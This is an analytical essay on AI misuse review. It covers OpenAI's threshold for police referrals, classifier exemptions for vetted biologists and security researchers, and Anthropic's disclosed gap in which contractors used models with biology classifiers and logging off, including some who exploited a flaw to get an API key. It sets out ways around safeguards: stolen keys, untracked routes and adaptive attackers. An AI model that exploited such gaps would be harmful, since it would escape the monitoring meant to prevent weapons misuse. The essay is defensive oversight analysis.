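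Whether 225 referrals are too many depends on what the police do with them. A check of firearms records places little burden on the user, but a visit from armed officers can be traumatic or even deadly. A false alert from gun-detection software led police to point their guns at the schoolboy in Baltimore County. Under the clearance rule for flags, a further check is worthwhile when its burden is smaller than the harm it can be expected to prevent, so a company and the police could agree on a mild first step for uncertain cases.

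Privacy matters even when the police behave well. People tell chatbots about anger, fantasies and suicidal thoughts that they have told nobody else. If they expect to be reported, some of those who most need help will stop talking, and the company will lose the warning signs it hoped to catch. In its letter, OpenAI presents its threshold as a balance between this concern and public safety. Privacy is a serious argument for reporting selectively, but a much weaker one for doing nothing beyond a ban when trained reviewers believe someone may kill people.

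OpenAI also has options between banning a user and calling the police. ChatGPT can direct users in distress to local helplines, and in April OpenAI announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted person to be notified when the user may need support. These measures suit someone who is struggling and might accept help, but they would probably do little to stop a determined attacker, who can decline to name anyone.

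Child-safety referrals show that large-scale reporting is possible. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports to the American clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. But American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and an illegal image is itself evidence of a crime. Reviewers of violent conversations have to predict what the user will do, because the conversation itself usually isn't evidence of a crime.

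The B.C. government (2026) wants Canada-wide rules with clear reporting thresholds for all AI companies. Tim Marple, formerly of OpenAI's investigations team, told NPR that the only people examining these safety systems are those who make money from them. A legal threshold would stop companies from choosing thresholds that suit them, and would give some protection to reviewers whose reasonable decisions turn out badly. It would still have to allow for judgement, because a fixed list of required signs would have the same problem as requiring a target, means and timing.

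### Judging the decision without hindsight

British Columbia's lawsuit argues that "one telephone call" to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police could have prevented the shooting. That is possible, but eight months passed between the ban and the attack. Gadget Review's *Did OpenAI Staff Know About Mass Shooter's Plans?* reports that police had previously seized firearms, so they apparently already knew of some danger. A call might therefore have changed little, or the police might have had the context needed to judge the chats, since violent chats are much more alarming when they come from someone whose guns the police once took away.

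Knowing what happened makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. Reviewers in June 2025 saw one disturbing account among many, and most people who write disturbing things to a chatbot never attack anyone. The strongest reply to this defence is the reported disagreement among staff, which means some of them recognised the danger without hindsight. Their warning deserved great weight if staff rarely urged referrals, say twice a year, but managers had less reason to treat this account as exceptional if staff urged them every day.

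An independent panel could test the decision fairly. It would receive the June 2025 file mixed with perhaps 200 others that OpenAI reviewed in the same months, with names and any evidence of what the users did later removed. The panel would have to exclude anyone who remembers the case from the news. If it picked this account and only a few others for referral, OpenAI's reviewers or managers made an avoidable mistake. If it picked 60, the fault would lie more with the threshold, and the panel would have shown how many people a better threshold would affect.

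For now, OpenAI would have to agree to such a test or be forced into it. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company is already asking a court to review an order to give documents to the province's privacy commissioner.

Hindsight can also distort the decisions that follow a disaster. The weaker judges in the bail study detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The extra detentions did not detectably change misconduct rates. Reviewers who have read about Tumbler Ridge may likewise start to refer users who merely resemble the shooter, such as angry teenagers with an interest in guns.

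OpenAI can learn whether its new criteria are better or merely broader only if the police report what they found. Even a short answer would help if it said whether officers found a weapon, a plan, a person in crisis, or nothing of concern. With a few hundred answers, the company could estimate the positive predictive value of its referrals and see which signs were informative. Otherwise, its reviewers will learn mainly from the rare cases that reach the news.

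## Clearing people in advance

An exemption loosens a safeguard before the classifier has flagged anything. A vaccine laboratory might ask for one because its virologists get a weaker model every time they mention a viral shell. The laboratory may well deserve it, but whoever approves the exemption is judging requests that nobody has written yet. If 40 researchers each send 50 requests a day on 250 working days, the exemption covers 500,000 requests a year.

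After an override, the company still has the conversation, the flag and the reviewer's decision, so it can check a sample of cleared flags and count the mistakes. An exemption may leave nothing to check. If the classifier never runs on the laboratory's traffic, the log will be empty whether the laboratory is researching vaccines or weapons.

Engineers can avoid this by letting the classifier score an exempt user's requests and record its flags without blocking anything. Anthropic tested its two-stage classifiers this way on a month of real traffic, so the method is practical. A company that stops blocking a trusted user's requests should check that it still records the flags.

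### The arithmetic of trusted travellers

Airports give lighter screening to passengers who have passed a background check. The argument for these trusted-traveller schemes is that screeners have limited time and spend most of it on people who pose no danger. If screeners spend less time on passengers known to be low-risk, they can search everyone else more carefully.

Whether this catches more attackers depends on how many attackers obtain trusted status. Let *D* be the share of attackers that ordinary screening catches, *D′* the share that screeners catch among unknown passengers once they have more time for them, and *d* the share that the lighter check catches. If a fraction *a* of attackers have trusted status, the scheme catches (1 − *a*)*D′* + *ad* of all attackers. That is an improvement only when

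*a* < (*D′* − *D*) / (*D′* − *d*).

Suppose ordinary screening catches 60% of attackers, more careful screening 70%, and the lighter check 40%. The scheme helps as long as fewer than a third of attackers get trusted status. If half of all passengers have trusted status, attackers must be less than two thirds as likely as other people to get it, which a decent background check can probably achieve.

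But if the airport uses the saved time to shorten the queues, *D′* equals *D*, and the scheme lowers detection as soon as any attacker gets trusted status. Shorter queues may be worth a small loss of detection, but they don't make the airport more secure. An AI company has the same choice when it exempts its biology customers, which removes their flags from the review queue. Its reviewers can read the remaining flags more carefully, or it can employ fewer reviewers.

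The information about people also has to be good. In CASRA's simulation of cabin baggage screening, software run on a quarter of the bags caught far fewer explosives than less sensitive software run on all of them. To catch as many, that quarter would have had to include about 70% of the attackers' bags.

### Searching in proportion to suspicion

William Press, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, proved in *Strong Profiling Is Not Mathematically Optimal for Discovering Rare Malfeasors* (2009) that checking people in proportion to how likely they are to be attackers is no better than choosing them at random. Under this strategy, someone who is 100 times as likely as another person to be an attacker is checked 100 times as often.

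Press considered one attacker hidden among *N* people, where person *i* is the attacker with probability *p*ᵢ. Each check picks person *i* with probability *q*ᵢ, regardless of whom earlier checks picked. Reaching person *i* takes 1/*q*ᵢ checks on average, so the expected number of checks before finding the attacker is

*p*₁/*q*₁ + *p*₂/*q*₂ + … + *p*ₙ/*q*ₙ, where *n* = *N*.

Choosing at random makes every *q*ᵢ equal to 1/*N*, and the sum is *N*. Checking in proportion to suspicion makes *q*ᵢ equal to *p*ᵢ, so each of the *N* terms is 1 and the sum is again *N*. The sum is smallest when *q*ᵢ is proportional to the square root of *p*ᵢ.

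The next table applies these rules to 10,000 people, 100 of whom are each 100 times as likely to be the attacker as any of the others. The attacker is therefore about as likely to be among those 100 as among the other 9,900.

| How often to check each person | Share of checks on the suspicious 100 | Average checks if the attacker is one of them | Average checks if the attacker is someone else | Overall average |
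|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 1% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| In proportion to suspicion | 50% | 199 | 19,900 | 10,000 |
| In proportion to its square root | 9% | 1,090 | 10,900 | 5,970 |

Checking people in proportion to suspicion finds an attacker among the 100 very quickly. But half the checks go to those 100 people, at least 99 of whom are innocent, and finding an attacker among the rest takes twice as long as with random checks. The square-root rule checks each suspicious person only ten times as often as anyone else, and cuts the overall average time to find an attacker by 40%.

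In the proof, Press assumes that the authority doesn't remember whom it has already checked. If it could rule people out for good, it would do best to start with the most suspicious person and work down the list. An AI company can remember more than a checkpoint does by recording which accounts its reviewers have read, but an account with a harmless history can still make a dangerous request later. Press also assumes that the probabilities are correct and that attackers don't adapt to the rule.

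The square-root rule never reduces anyone's checks to zero. A person who is one ten-thousandth as suspicious as average still gets a hundredth of the average number of checks. If a group is fully exempt, the search never finds an attacker in that group.

### Learning who gets through

Attackers adapt to screening. In *Carnival Booth* (2002), Samidh Chakrabarti and Aaron Strauss, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined the system that picked American passengers for extra screening. Passengers can usually tell whether they have received extra screening, so a terrorist group can learn which of its members the profile clears and choose one of them for the attack.

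If an airport searches 10% of passengers at random, every attacker has a 10% chance of being searched on each trip and can't use earlier trips to predict whether they will be searched on the next. If the airport instead uses all those searches on people who fit a profile, an attacker who doesn't fit it won't be searched.

Larger groups have an advantage because they need only one member with clearance. If each of *k* members independently has a chance *c* of being cleared, the chance that at least one is cleared is 1 − (1 − *c*)^*k*. A profile that clears half of all attackers would clear at least one member of a group of five 97% of the time. If vetting cleared only 5% of attackers, the chance would be 23%. Good vetting therefore helps a lot, even against a group. The argument is also weaker for a lone attacker, who has nobody else to send.

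An AI company can hardly keep its exemptions secret from the people who have them. An approved laboratory knows it is approved, and ordinary Claude users get a notice whenever a classifier switches them to a weaker model. The company should assume that an attacker with an exemption knows about it, and rely on safeguards that work even then.

### Random checks of people already cleared

In March 2016 a flight attendant at Los Angeles airport was selected for a random check at a point where airline crew normally skip screening. She abandoned her bags and ran, and officers found about 30 kilograms of cocaine in them. She had passed a background check, and her employer could truthfully have confirmed her job, but the random check worked because it didn't depend on either.

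Random checks are even more useful against someone who needs repeated help. *Anthropic's* *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a person without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. If the company examines a random share *c* of an exempt user's exchanges and recognises a share *D* of the harmful ones, the chance of catching the user within *n* harmful exchanges is

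1 − (1 − *cD*)^*n*.

If 5% of exchanges are examined and 80% of the harmful ones among them are recognised, the chance of catching a user at least once is 4% for one harmful exchange but 87% for 50. An airport attacker may need only one trip, so the same checks would catch about 1 attacker in 25.

The 87% is optimistic because a disguise that fools a reviewer once may fool the same reviewer 50 times. An expert who needs only one missing step faces just the 4% chance of being caught. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker when a little guidance is enough, although it considers that threat less likely.

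Random checks also show whether the vetting works. If reviewers examine 3,000 randomly chosen exchanges from exempt users and find no misuse, the true rate of misuse is probably below 1 in 1,000, provided the reviewers would have recognised it. They will expect to find nothing in the work of approved scientists, so the company needs to plant test cases among the exchanges. The company can do these checks only if it has kept the exchanges.

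### PreCheck, crew lanes and Quiet Skies

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has run PreCheck, the main American trusted-traveller scheme, since 2011. Applicants give fingerprints and pass criminal and immigration checks. Members can leave laptops in their bags and keep light jackets on, but their bags still go through the X-ray machine. The TSA doesn't guarantee anyone the faster lane, so members can face ordinary screening without warning.

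The TSA then opened the faster lane to people who had never applied. Under a practice called Managed Inclusion, staff moved passengers out of the ordinary queue if dogs or swabs found no trace of explosive and behaviour detection officers noticed nothing unusual. The Government Accountability Office reported in December 2014 that the TSA had tested the separate parts but not yet the whole system. The Office had already found little evidence that behaviour detection worked. In September 2015 the TSA ended the version that relied on swabs and behaviour officers.

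Automated rules also gave PreCheck to some people who hadn't applied. In 2015 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general described one of them, a former member of a domestic terrorist group with convictions for murder and explosives offences. A screening officer recognised the traveller from news coverage and told a supervisor, who let the traveller use the faster lane anyway. Outside knowledge like the officer's can justify more screening than the automated rules require, so staff who deal with exempt people need clear authority to suspend an exemption in a particular case.

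Airline crew had a broader exemption. Under the Known Crewmember programme, pilots and flight attendants could skip physical screening after staff checked their identity and employment against a database. In August 2024 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry reported that a flaw in a website small airlines used to manage their crew lists had let them add a fictitious employee. The TSA replied that it didn't rely on that database alone to verify crew. Even so, a list of people who can skip screening is an obvious target, and careful vetting of real pilots doesn't stop an attacker from adding a fake one.

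Under its Quiet Skies programme, by contrast, the TSA used travel patterns and intelligence to choose passengers for extra screening, and air marshals watched some of them in flight. In 2020 the inspector general found that the TSA had no performance goals or measures to show whether the programme worked. Kristi Noem, as secretary of homeland security, ended it in June 2025. She said it cost about $200 million a year and had never stopped a terrorist attack.

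Noem's department also alleged that the programme had been used for political favours. It said that the TSA had flagged Senator Jeanne Shaheen's husband because of a travelling companion, then exempted him after the senator contacted the agency. The senator's office replied that she had complained about invasive searches but hadn't known that he was on a watch list or that the agency had removed him from it. The exemption may have been a favour, or it may have been a correction that any wrongly flagged passenger deserved. A reason written down at the time, and based on a rule for all passengers, would make it much easier to tell which.

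### Exemptions for biologists and security researchers

Anthropic has exempted some organisations from its biology classifiers since it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. At launch, it required an established relationship with the organisation, and checked that the organisation was legitimate, had basic security and had followed the usage policy. Staff vetted each one by hand. Approved users got "targeted exemptions from certain classifier actions", and Anthropic continued to monitor them.

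Anthropic also recognised that people might exploit exemptions granted to others. It paid outside firms to watch black markets for leaked API keys (the passwords that let software use a model), especially those of exempt organisations. Anyone using a stolen key from such an organisation also gets its exemption, much as someone falsely listed in a crew database would get a crew member's.

By September 2026 Anthropic was offering vetted users looser safeguards on its models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, through two programmes. The Life Sciences Verification Program lets professionals work under safeguards designed for biological research and development, but keeps the safeguards in other fields. The Cyber Verification Program covers defensive security work. It began with certain Opus and Sonnet models, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos. Anthropic's announcement includes no separate logging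 rules for either programme.

This exemption is narrower than switching off all the classifiers. A vaccine researcher gets more help with viruses, but no extra help with breaking into computers. If an impostor passes the vetting, or someone steals the researcher's account, the safeguards outside biology still apply.

The government also has a say in who qualifies. DIGIT reported in July 2026 that a group of American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for others. Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations at launch. A laboratory's nationality may help in assessing the risk that a hostile state is behind it, but is little help in judging whether a member of its staff is dangerous. Restricting access by nationality also shuts out vaccine researchers in allied countries until Anthropic and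 the government reach an agreement.

OpenAI accepts more of its applicants as individuals. When it launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, people could verify their identity online, and companies could apply for a whole team. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. Approved users face fewer obstacles in defensive security work, but OpenAI still forbids them to steal data, create malware or test systems without authorisation. Proof of identity makes it easier to find someone after an attack and harder for them to return after a ban, but it is much less useful as evidence that they are harmless.

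Access seems to depend partly on logging. When OpenAI expanded the programme in April 2026, it warned that it might restrict its most permissive models for customers whose conversations it could not see. The condition is sensible because the company is giving up the automatic block and needs another way to notice misuse.

OpenAI announced a special access programme for biology alongside GPT-5 in August 2025. It offered a less restricted model to vetted institutions working in areas such as biodefence. Those users could get detailed answers on research with both good and harmful uses, but OpenAI still aimed to block help with developing biological weapons.

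### The contractor gap at Anthropic

While Anthropic was vetting laboratories by hand, about 50,000 contractors were using its models without biology classifiers. The company disclosed this on 14 August in its August *Risk Report* (2026). The contractors worked on human feedback platforms, where people talk to a model and judge its answers to help improve it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the details.

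From May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026, the classifiers didn't run on any traffic from the platforms. During that time, the contractors generated about 133 million exchanges. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with a model instead of just rating a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of the vendors' checks could not have stopped even an attacker with few resources. Anthropic acknowledged that a vendor could probably have hired such an attacker for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

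The cause was a software setting that marked traffic as internal. It switched off both blocking and logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Anyone looking for harmful requests later had to go back to the raw transcripts. The next table compares this with arrangements that Anthropic chose deliberately.

| Users | Live blocking in biology | Record for later review |
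|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users of Fable 5 | On | Anthropic keeps traffic for 30 days |
| Business customers with zero data retention | On | Anthropic keeps no conversations |
| Organisations with a vetted exemption | Partly off | Anthropic continues to monitor |
| Contractors, May 2025 to April 2026 | Off | No flags, only raw transcripts |

Eligible businesses can use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention while they wait for Anthropic to roll out Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. This removes one of their two layers of protection. The contractors had neither layer, although nobody had assessed them as carefully as the exempt laboratories.

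Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that the contractors had sent. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of transcript | Marked high risk | Staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams on the same platforms | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both good and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

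That conclusion is probably right. People who want to build a biological weapon are extremely rare, the gap wasn't public, and few of them would have thought of taking a job rating chatbot answers. If 1 person in 100,000 had such plans, surely an overestimate, a random group of 50,000 would most likely include none. But the group wasn't entirely random, because an attacker who learned of the gap could have applied for a job.

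The review is weakest for red-teaming, where such an attacker would most likely have been. Anthropic itself named red-teaming as the way such an attacker could get access, and a red-teamer has a perfect excuse for asking about weapons. Staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. By the 3/*n* rule, finding no problems in 30 transcripts is compatible with problems in up to about 10% of them all, or nearly 40 transcripts. Reading the other 348 would take a few people a few days.

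The short conversations are also less reassuring than they seem, because someone could have got sustained help by spreading questions over many of them. Each contractor had about 2,660 exchanges on average over the eleven months. A better check would combine all of each contractor's biology questions and look for a project that develops over time. It should include the model's answers, since an innocent-looking question can lead to a dangerous answer.

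More importantly, Anthropic concluded that the discovery implies an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Its February *Risk Report* (2026) had rated the risk of someone using its models to produce known types of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". The report listed the manual vetting of exempt users as one of the protections, but at the time 50,000 people had a broader exemption that the company had overlooked. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low.

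A second incident supports that conclusion. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to a few contractors who had exploited a flaw to get an API key and use models outside their assigned work. This access stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, with no blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody took the models themselves or reached customer data.

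The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that those contractors were working on biological weapons, and worries more that someone used the access to copy the model's abilities. He also points out that if someone claimed to have beaten Anthropic's classifiers, there would now be a good chance that they had found a way around them. Anthropic's bug bounty pays people to trick the classifiers into passing a harmful request, so even if every tester failed, it wouldn't reveal traffic that never reaches the classifiers.

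Counting flags could have exposed the gap much sooner. The platforms carried nearly 3 million exchanges a week, which would have produced about 1,400 flags at the 0.05% refusal rate that Anthropic measured on ordinary traffic. The true figure might have been far lower, because contractors ask different questions from customers and the early classifiers covered only biology. But even at a hundredth of that rate, a week without any flags would have been a clear sign that something was wrong.

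The company could also send a harmless test message, which every classifier should recognise, through each platform and type of account once a day. If no flag appears in the log, an engineer investigates. This tests every route to the model, including routes that nobody thinks of as exemptions. The company would still need a complete list of routes, and Anthropic's February report overlooked the human feedback platforms.

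### What blocking costs biologists

None of this is a good reason to refuse laboratories exemptions. The contractors skipped the classifiers because of a software setting, so closing the vetting programmes would not have stopped them, but it would have hurt researchers with a strong case for access. After the August 2026 update, Anthropic said that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

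Precise classifiers can't fully solve this, because the same work can be both dangerous and valuable. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Even a classifier that interpreted requests for help with such work perfectly would still need information about who was asking and why.

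The stronger model offers benefits. Anthropic had outside laboratories test proteins that Mythos 5.1 had designed to attach to 12 biological targets, an early step in developing many drugs. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. To get ten working designs, a laboratory would have to make about 20 instead of the usual 67 to 100. One target was a protein from the deadly Nipah virus, so this is also the kind of research that a virology classifier should flag.

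According to Anthropic's *expanding support for scientists*, blocked researchers in biology and chemistry could still use the Opus models, so they lose only the difference in value between those models and the one they can't use. Suppose that difference is worth $100,000 a year to a laboratory, and that misuse by a well-equipped laboratory would do $1 billion of harm on average. An exemption would then be worthwhile if the chance of misuse was below 1 in 10,000 a year. If random checks stopped 87% of misuse in time, the limit would rise to about 1 in 1,300. Monitoring could allow a company to exempt many more laboratories at the same level of risk.

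A professional title alone doesn't meet either limit. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. An exemption should therefore cover a particular project and expire when the project ends. If a laboratory approved for flu vaccine work asks about nerve agents, that approval shouldn't count in its favour.

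### Meta's cross-check

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran a programme called cross-check that gave some important users' posts extra review before the company removed them. The Wall Street Journal revealed in September 2021 that the programme had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. Some were completely exempt from certain rules. For others, posts that seemed to break the rules stayed up until an employee reviewed them, and often that review never happened.

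The programme began with a reasonable aim. Meta was trying to enforce its content rules about 100 million times a day, so even a 1% error rate would mean a million mistakes a day. Those mistakes would include removing a journalist's evidence of a war crime or an opposition politician's speech. Reviewing such posts a second time protects the public as well as the people who wrote them.

In December 2022, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, concluded that the cross-check programme served Meta's business interests more than its stated commitment to human rights. Reviews took more than five days on average, and the posts stayed up in the meantime, when most people were likely to see them. In 2019, a famous footballer posted intimate pictures of a woman without her consent, and the post got 56 million views before Meta removed it. The Board also found that Meta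 had not tracked whether cross-check led to more accurate decisions than its ordinary process.

The Board wanted Meta to hide posts that seemed to break its most serious rules until they were reviewed. Fallback already does something similar for chatbots. The Board also asked Meta to separate people who need protection for the sake of public debate from those who matter commercially. In March 2023, Meta agreed to adopt 26 of the Board's 32 recommendations in full or in part.

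Meta had by then added a second system that could select any user's post for extra review, based on features such as its topic and how many people were likely to see it. This is much closer to an override than to an exemption, because it depends on the case and a person still decides. An AI company could do the same for biologists without institutional backing by giving their flags priority in the review queue instead of switching the classifier off.

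The commercial pressure will be familiar to AI companies. A drug company that spends millions of dollars a year on a model can complain to a sales manager, while a doctoral student can only click a feedback button. Anthropic's 2025 requirement of an established relationship made sense for security, because a long record is harder to fake, but it also favoured existing customers. A company could keep sales out of the decision by leaving exemptions to staff who don't know what the applicant spends. It could also publish how many large customers and small laboratories apply, and how many of each it approves.

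## Whether findings about bags hold for text

Research on baggage screening is a good guide to reviewing AI flags only if the two jobs share whatever causes screeners' mistakes. The argument that they do has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Screeners make mistakes because threats are rare, false alarms are frequent and feedback is weak, and not because they are looking at X-ray images.
2. People who review AI misuse flags also face rare threats, frequent false alarms and weak feedback.
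3. Those reviewers will therefore make the same mistakes, such as dismissing true alarms.

If the first premise is true, people should make the same mistakes in jobs that don't involve searching images. Doctors and computer security analysts, for example, deal with long streams of automated warnings, mostly by reading them.

### Doctors who override drug alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors when an order looks dangerous, for example because the patient has an allergy or weak kidneys, and doctors can usually override the warning. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts. Pharmacists and doctors who checked the records afterwards judged 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. The range was 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts, but 0% to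 95% for alerts about drug interactions. Results varied partly because the researchers in each study set their own criteria.

Two of the studies have enough detail to estimate how many good warnings doctors ignored. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers 4,120 kidney alerts, and *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug-interaction alerts in primary care. Each checked a sample of a few hundred overrides, and the next table assumes that the rest were like those in the sample.

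| Share of all alerts | Kidney alerts | Drug-interaction alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 22% | 40% |
| Overridden appropriately | 23% | 41% |
| Overridden inappropriately | 55% | 19% |

The drug-interaction figure may be too high, because that sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often. At least half of the kidney alerts were worth heeding, yet doctors overrode at least 70% of those. False kidney alerts are therefore unlikely to explain the overrides. But kidney alerts made up only 2% of the 197,288 alerts the software raised, and doctors may have dismissed them along with the rest. If so, reviewers could wrongly override a precise classifier's flags because they share a review queue with a poor classifier's.

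Many doctors also don't record why they override an alert. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that prescribers at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts, and gave no reason for 37.7%.

These studies show that people dismiss correct warnings in text as well as in images. They are weaker evidence about people who review an AI classifier's blocks, because a doctor who overrides an alert is defending an order they have just written. The doctor is more like the biologist whose request was blocked than the person who reviews the block.

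### Analysts who read security alerts

Security analysts are more like AI reviewers, since they judge other people's behaviour. Software monitors a company's network and raises an alert when something matches a rule, and the analyst decides whether to investigate. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large operation, where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. That is 1 in 10,000, compared with the 1 in 640 assumed for Iris.

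*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested how false alarms affect people in this job. The analysis covered 51 volunteers, recruited mainly through computing courses and mailing lists at an American university. They judged 50 alerts about "impossible travel", where one user seems to log in from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time separating the logins. Half the alerts were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The volunteers didn't know these rates and got no feedback.

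| | 50% of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms escalated (mean) | 78% | 69% |
| False alarms escalated (estimated from the means) | 28% | 23% |
| Escalated alerts that were real (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Time on the task (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The share of escalations that were real fell from 80% to 33% almost entirely because the second group had far fewer true alarms to find. If people who escalate 78% of true alarms and 28% of false ones worked through that group's queue, about 31% of their escalations would be real. The second group wasn't noticeably worse at telling true alarms from false ones.

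On average, the second group also missed more attacks, as the prevalence effect predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant. With about 25 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 17 percentage points or more, so it can't rule out a moderate effect. The second group took 40% longer, which counts against the idea that people always give up sooner when threats are rare. The paper contrasts its result with an earlier experiment on malicious emails, in which detection suffered only when 99% of messages were harmless. In many AI review queues, the share of harmless items is probably at least that high.

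For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 people from seven security operations centres. The 99% is one analyst's estimate. Most of those alarms were what another analyst called "benign triggers", where the rule matched correctly but the behaviour was legitimate, as when a company knowingly keeps an outdated version of Java. A misuse classifier that flags a vaccine researcher's question about virology raises the same kind of alarm.

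Some analysts who worked for outside customers forwarded many doubtful alarms instead of ignoring them, because they feared fines or looking incompetent. But Alahmadi and colleagues also describe the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target. New software detected the attackers' malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where staff took no action. They may have distrusted the software. Security staff had also turned off its automatic deletion of malicious files.

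### When rare threats make readers stricter

People can also widen a category when examples of it become rarer, and one of the experiments that showed this was a reading task. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) had people judge 240 research proposals as an ethics board would. When clearly unethical proposals became rarer after the first 96, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones. In experiments with coloured dots, the effect persisted even when the researchers told people to stay consistent and paid them for doing so.

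*'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness* (Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern among 138 students who judged whether short descriptions showed mental illness. As clear cases fell from 33% to 4% of the descriptions, the students' idea of mental illness widened. The effect was small, and the study had only about a 65% chance of detecting it.

Feedback after every answer pushes people, even experts, back towards answering "no threat". Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, found this effect among medical professionals who sorted images of blood cells, though it was smaller than among novices. Even without feedback, people can become reluctant to report a target if they already know that targets are rare. Lyu and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers told people the rate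 in advance, and others with radiologists, who know from their work how rare cancer is.

The first premise is wrong about weak feedback, which doesn't make people miss rare threats and may even protect against this. People seem to miss rare threats because they expect them to be rare, and they can get that expectation from feedback, experience or a manager. The premise also understates the importance of the images. In Huegli and colleagues' 2022 experiment, screeners ignored more true alarms when electronics stayed in the bag, although the software was equally accurate. For someone reviewing AI conversations, the equivalent of a cluttered bag is a conversation about virology that they only partly understand.

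### How a flagged conversation differs from a bag

The second premise is broadly true, but in a queue of only flagged text, rare threats and frequent false alarms are the same thing. Airport screeners also see bags that set off no alarm, so the two can vary separately there. Several other differences affect how far the findings apply to text.

Reviewers can take their time rereading a conversation, while a screener has a few seconds per bag. The extra time should reduce hasty mistakes, but people don't necessarily use it. In the security-alert experiment, volunteers could return to any alert, but only four of 52 changed an answer or a confidence rating, and they did so on a total of ten alerts. The volunteers in Wolfe's original baggage experiment had no time limit either, and they still missed rare targets.

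Reviewers have to infer intent from a text, whereas screeners can see a bomb in a bag. The reviewer's job is therefore harder, so reviewers probably rely even more on their expectation that a flag is false. Misuse is also less clearly defined than guns are, which leaves more room for the category to widen in the way Levari and colleagues found. The same reviewers could therefore both miss skilled attackers and wrongly uphold flags on awkward but harmless users.

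A blocked user risks little by trying again, whereas someone caught with a bomb goes to prison. If a classifier stops 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, a user who makes ten will get through at least once 65% of the time, but will also set off about nine flags. Real threats in an AI queue therefore tend to come in clusters, an advantage baggage screeners don't have. Reviewers can use it only if the software groups flags by account instead of showing them one at a time.

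A misuse classifier has often blocked a request before a reviewer sees it. If the reviewer then wrongly clears a request for help with a weapon, the user keeps the account but still hasn't received the dangerous answer, whereas a baggage screener who wrongly clears an alarm lets a bomb onto the plane. The same error rate would therefore do less immediate harm in reviewing requests than in screening bags. Blocking doesn't reduce the harm if the user is planning a shooting and needs no answer from the model. Reviewers of flags also can't become complacent about unflagged items, because they never see any. The findings about unflagged bombs apply instead to the managers who decide whether to audit unflagged traffic.

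Finally, opening a bag shows whether it contains a bomb, but a company may never learn what a banned user intended. Going by the feedback experiments, this lack of feedback should make reviewers somewhat less inclined to clear everything. It also means that a company can't learn its reviewers' error rate from ordinary work, whichever way they err.

### Limits of the screening experiments

The evidence has weaknesses even when applied only to bags. Most of it comes from simulations, where missing a bomb has no real consequences. People might be more careful at a real checkpoint. But in Evans and colleagues' hospital study, radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic than in the experimental session, so simulations may just as well overstate how well people perform.

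Threats were also far more common in these experiments than at a real checkpoint. Bombs appeared in about 4% of the images in Huegli and colleagues' 2022 experiment, and threats of any kind appeared in 24% in their 2025 experiment. Laboratory research on prevalence offers little evidence about much rarer targets, because most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets in 2% to 5% of images, and few had them in less than 1%.

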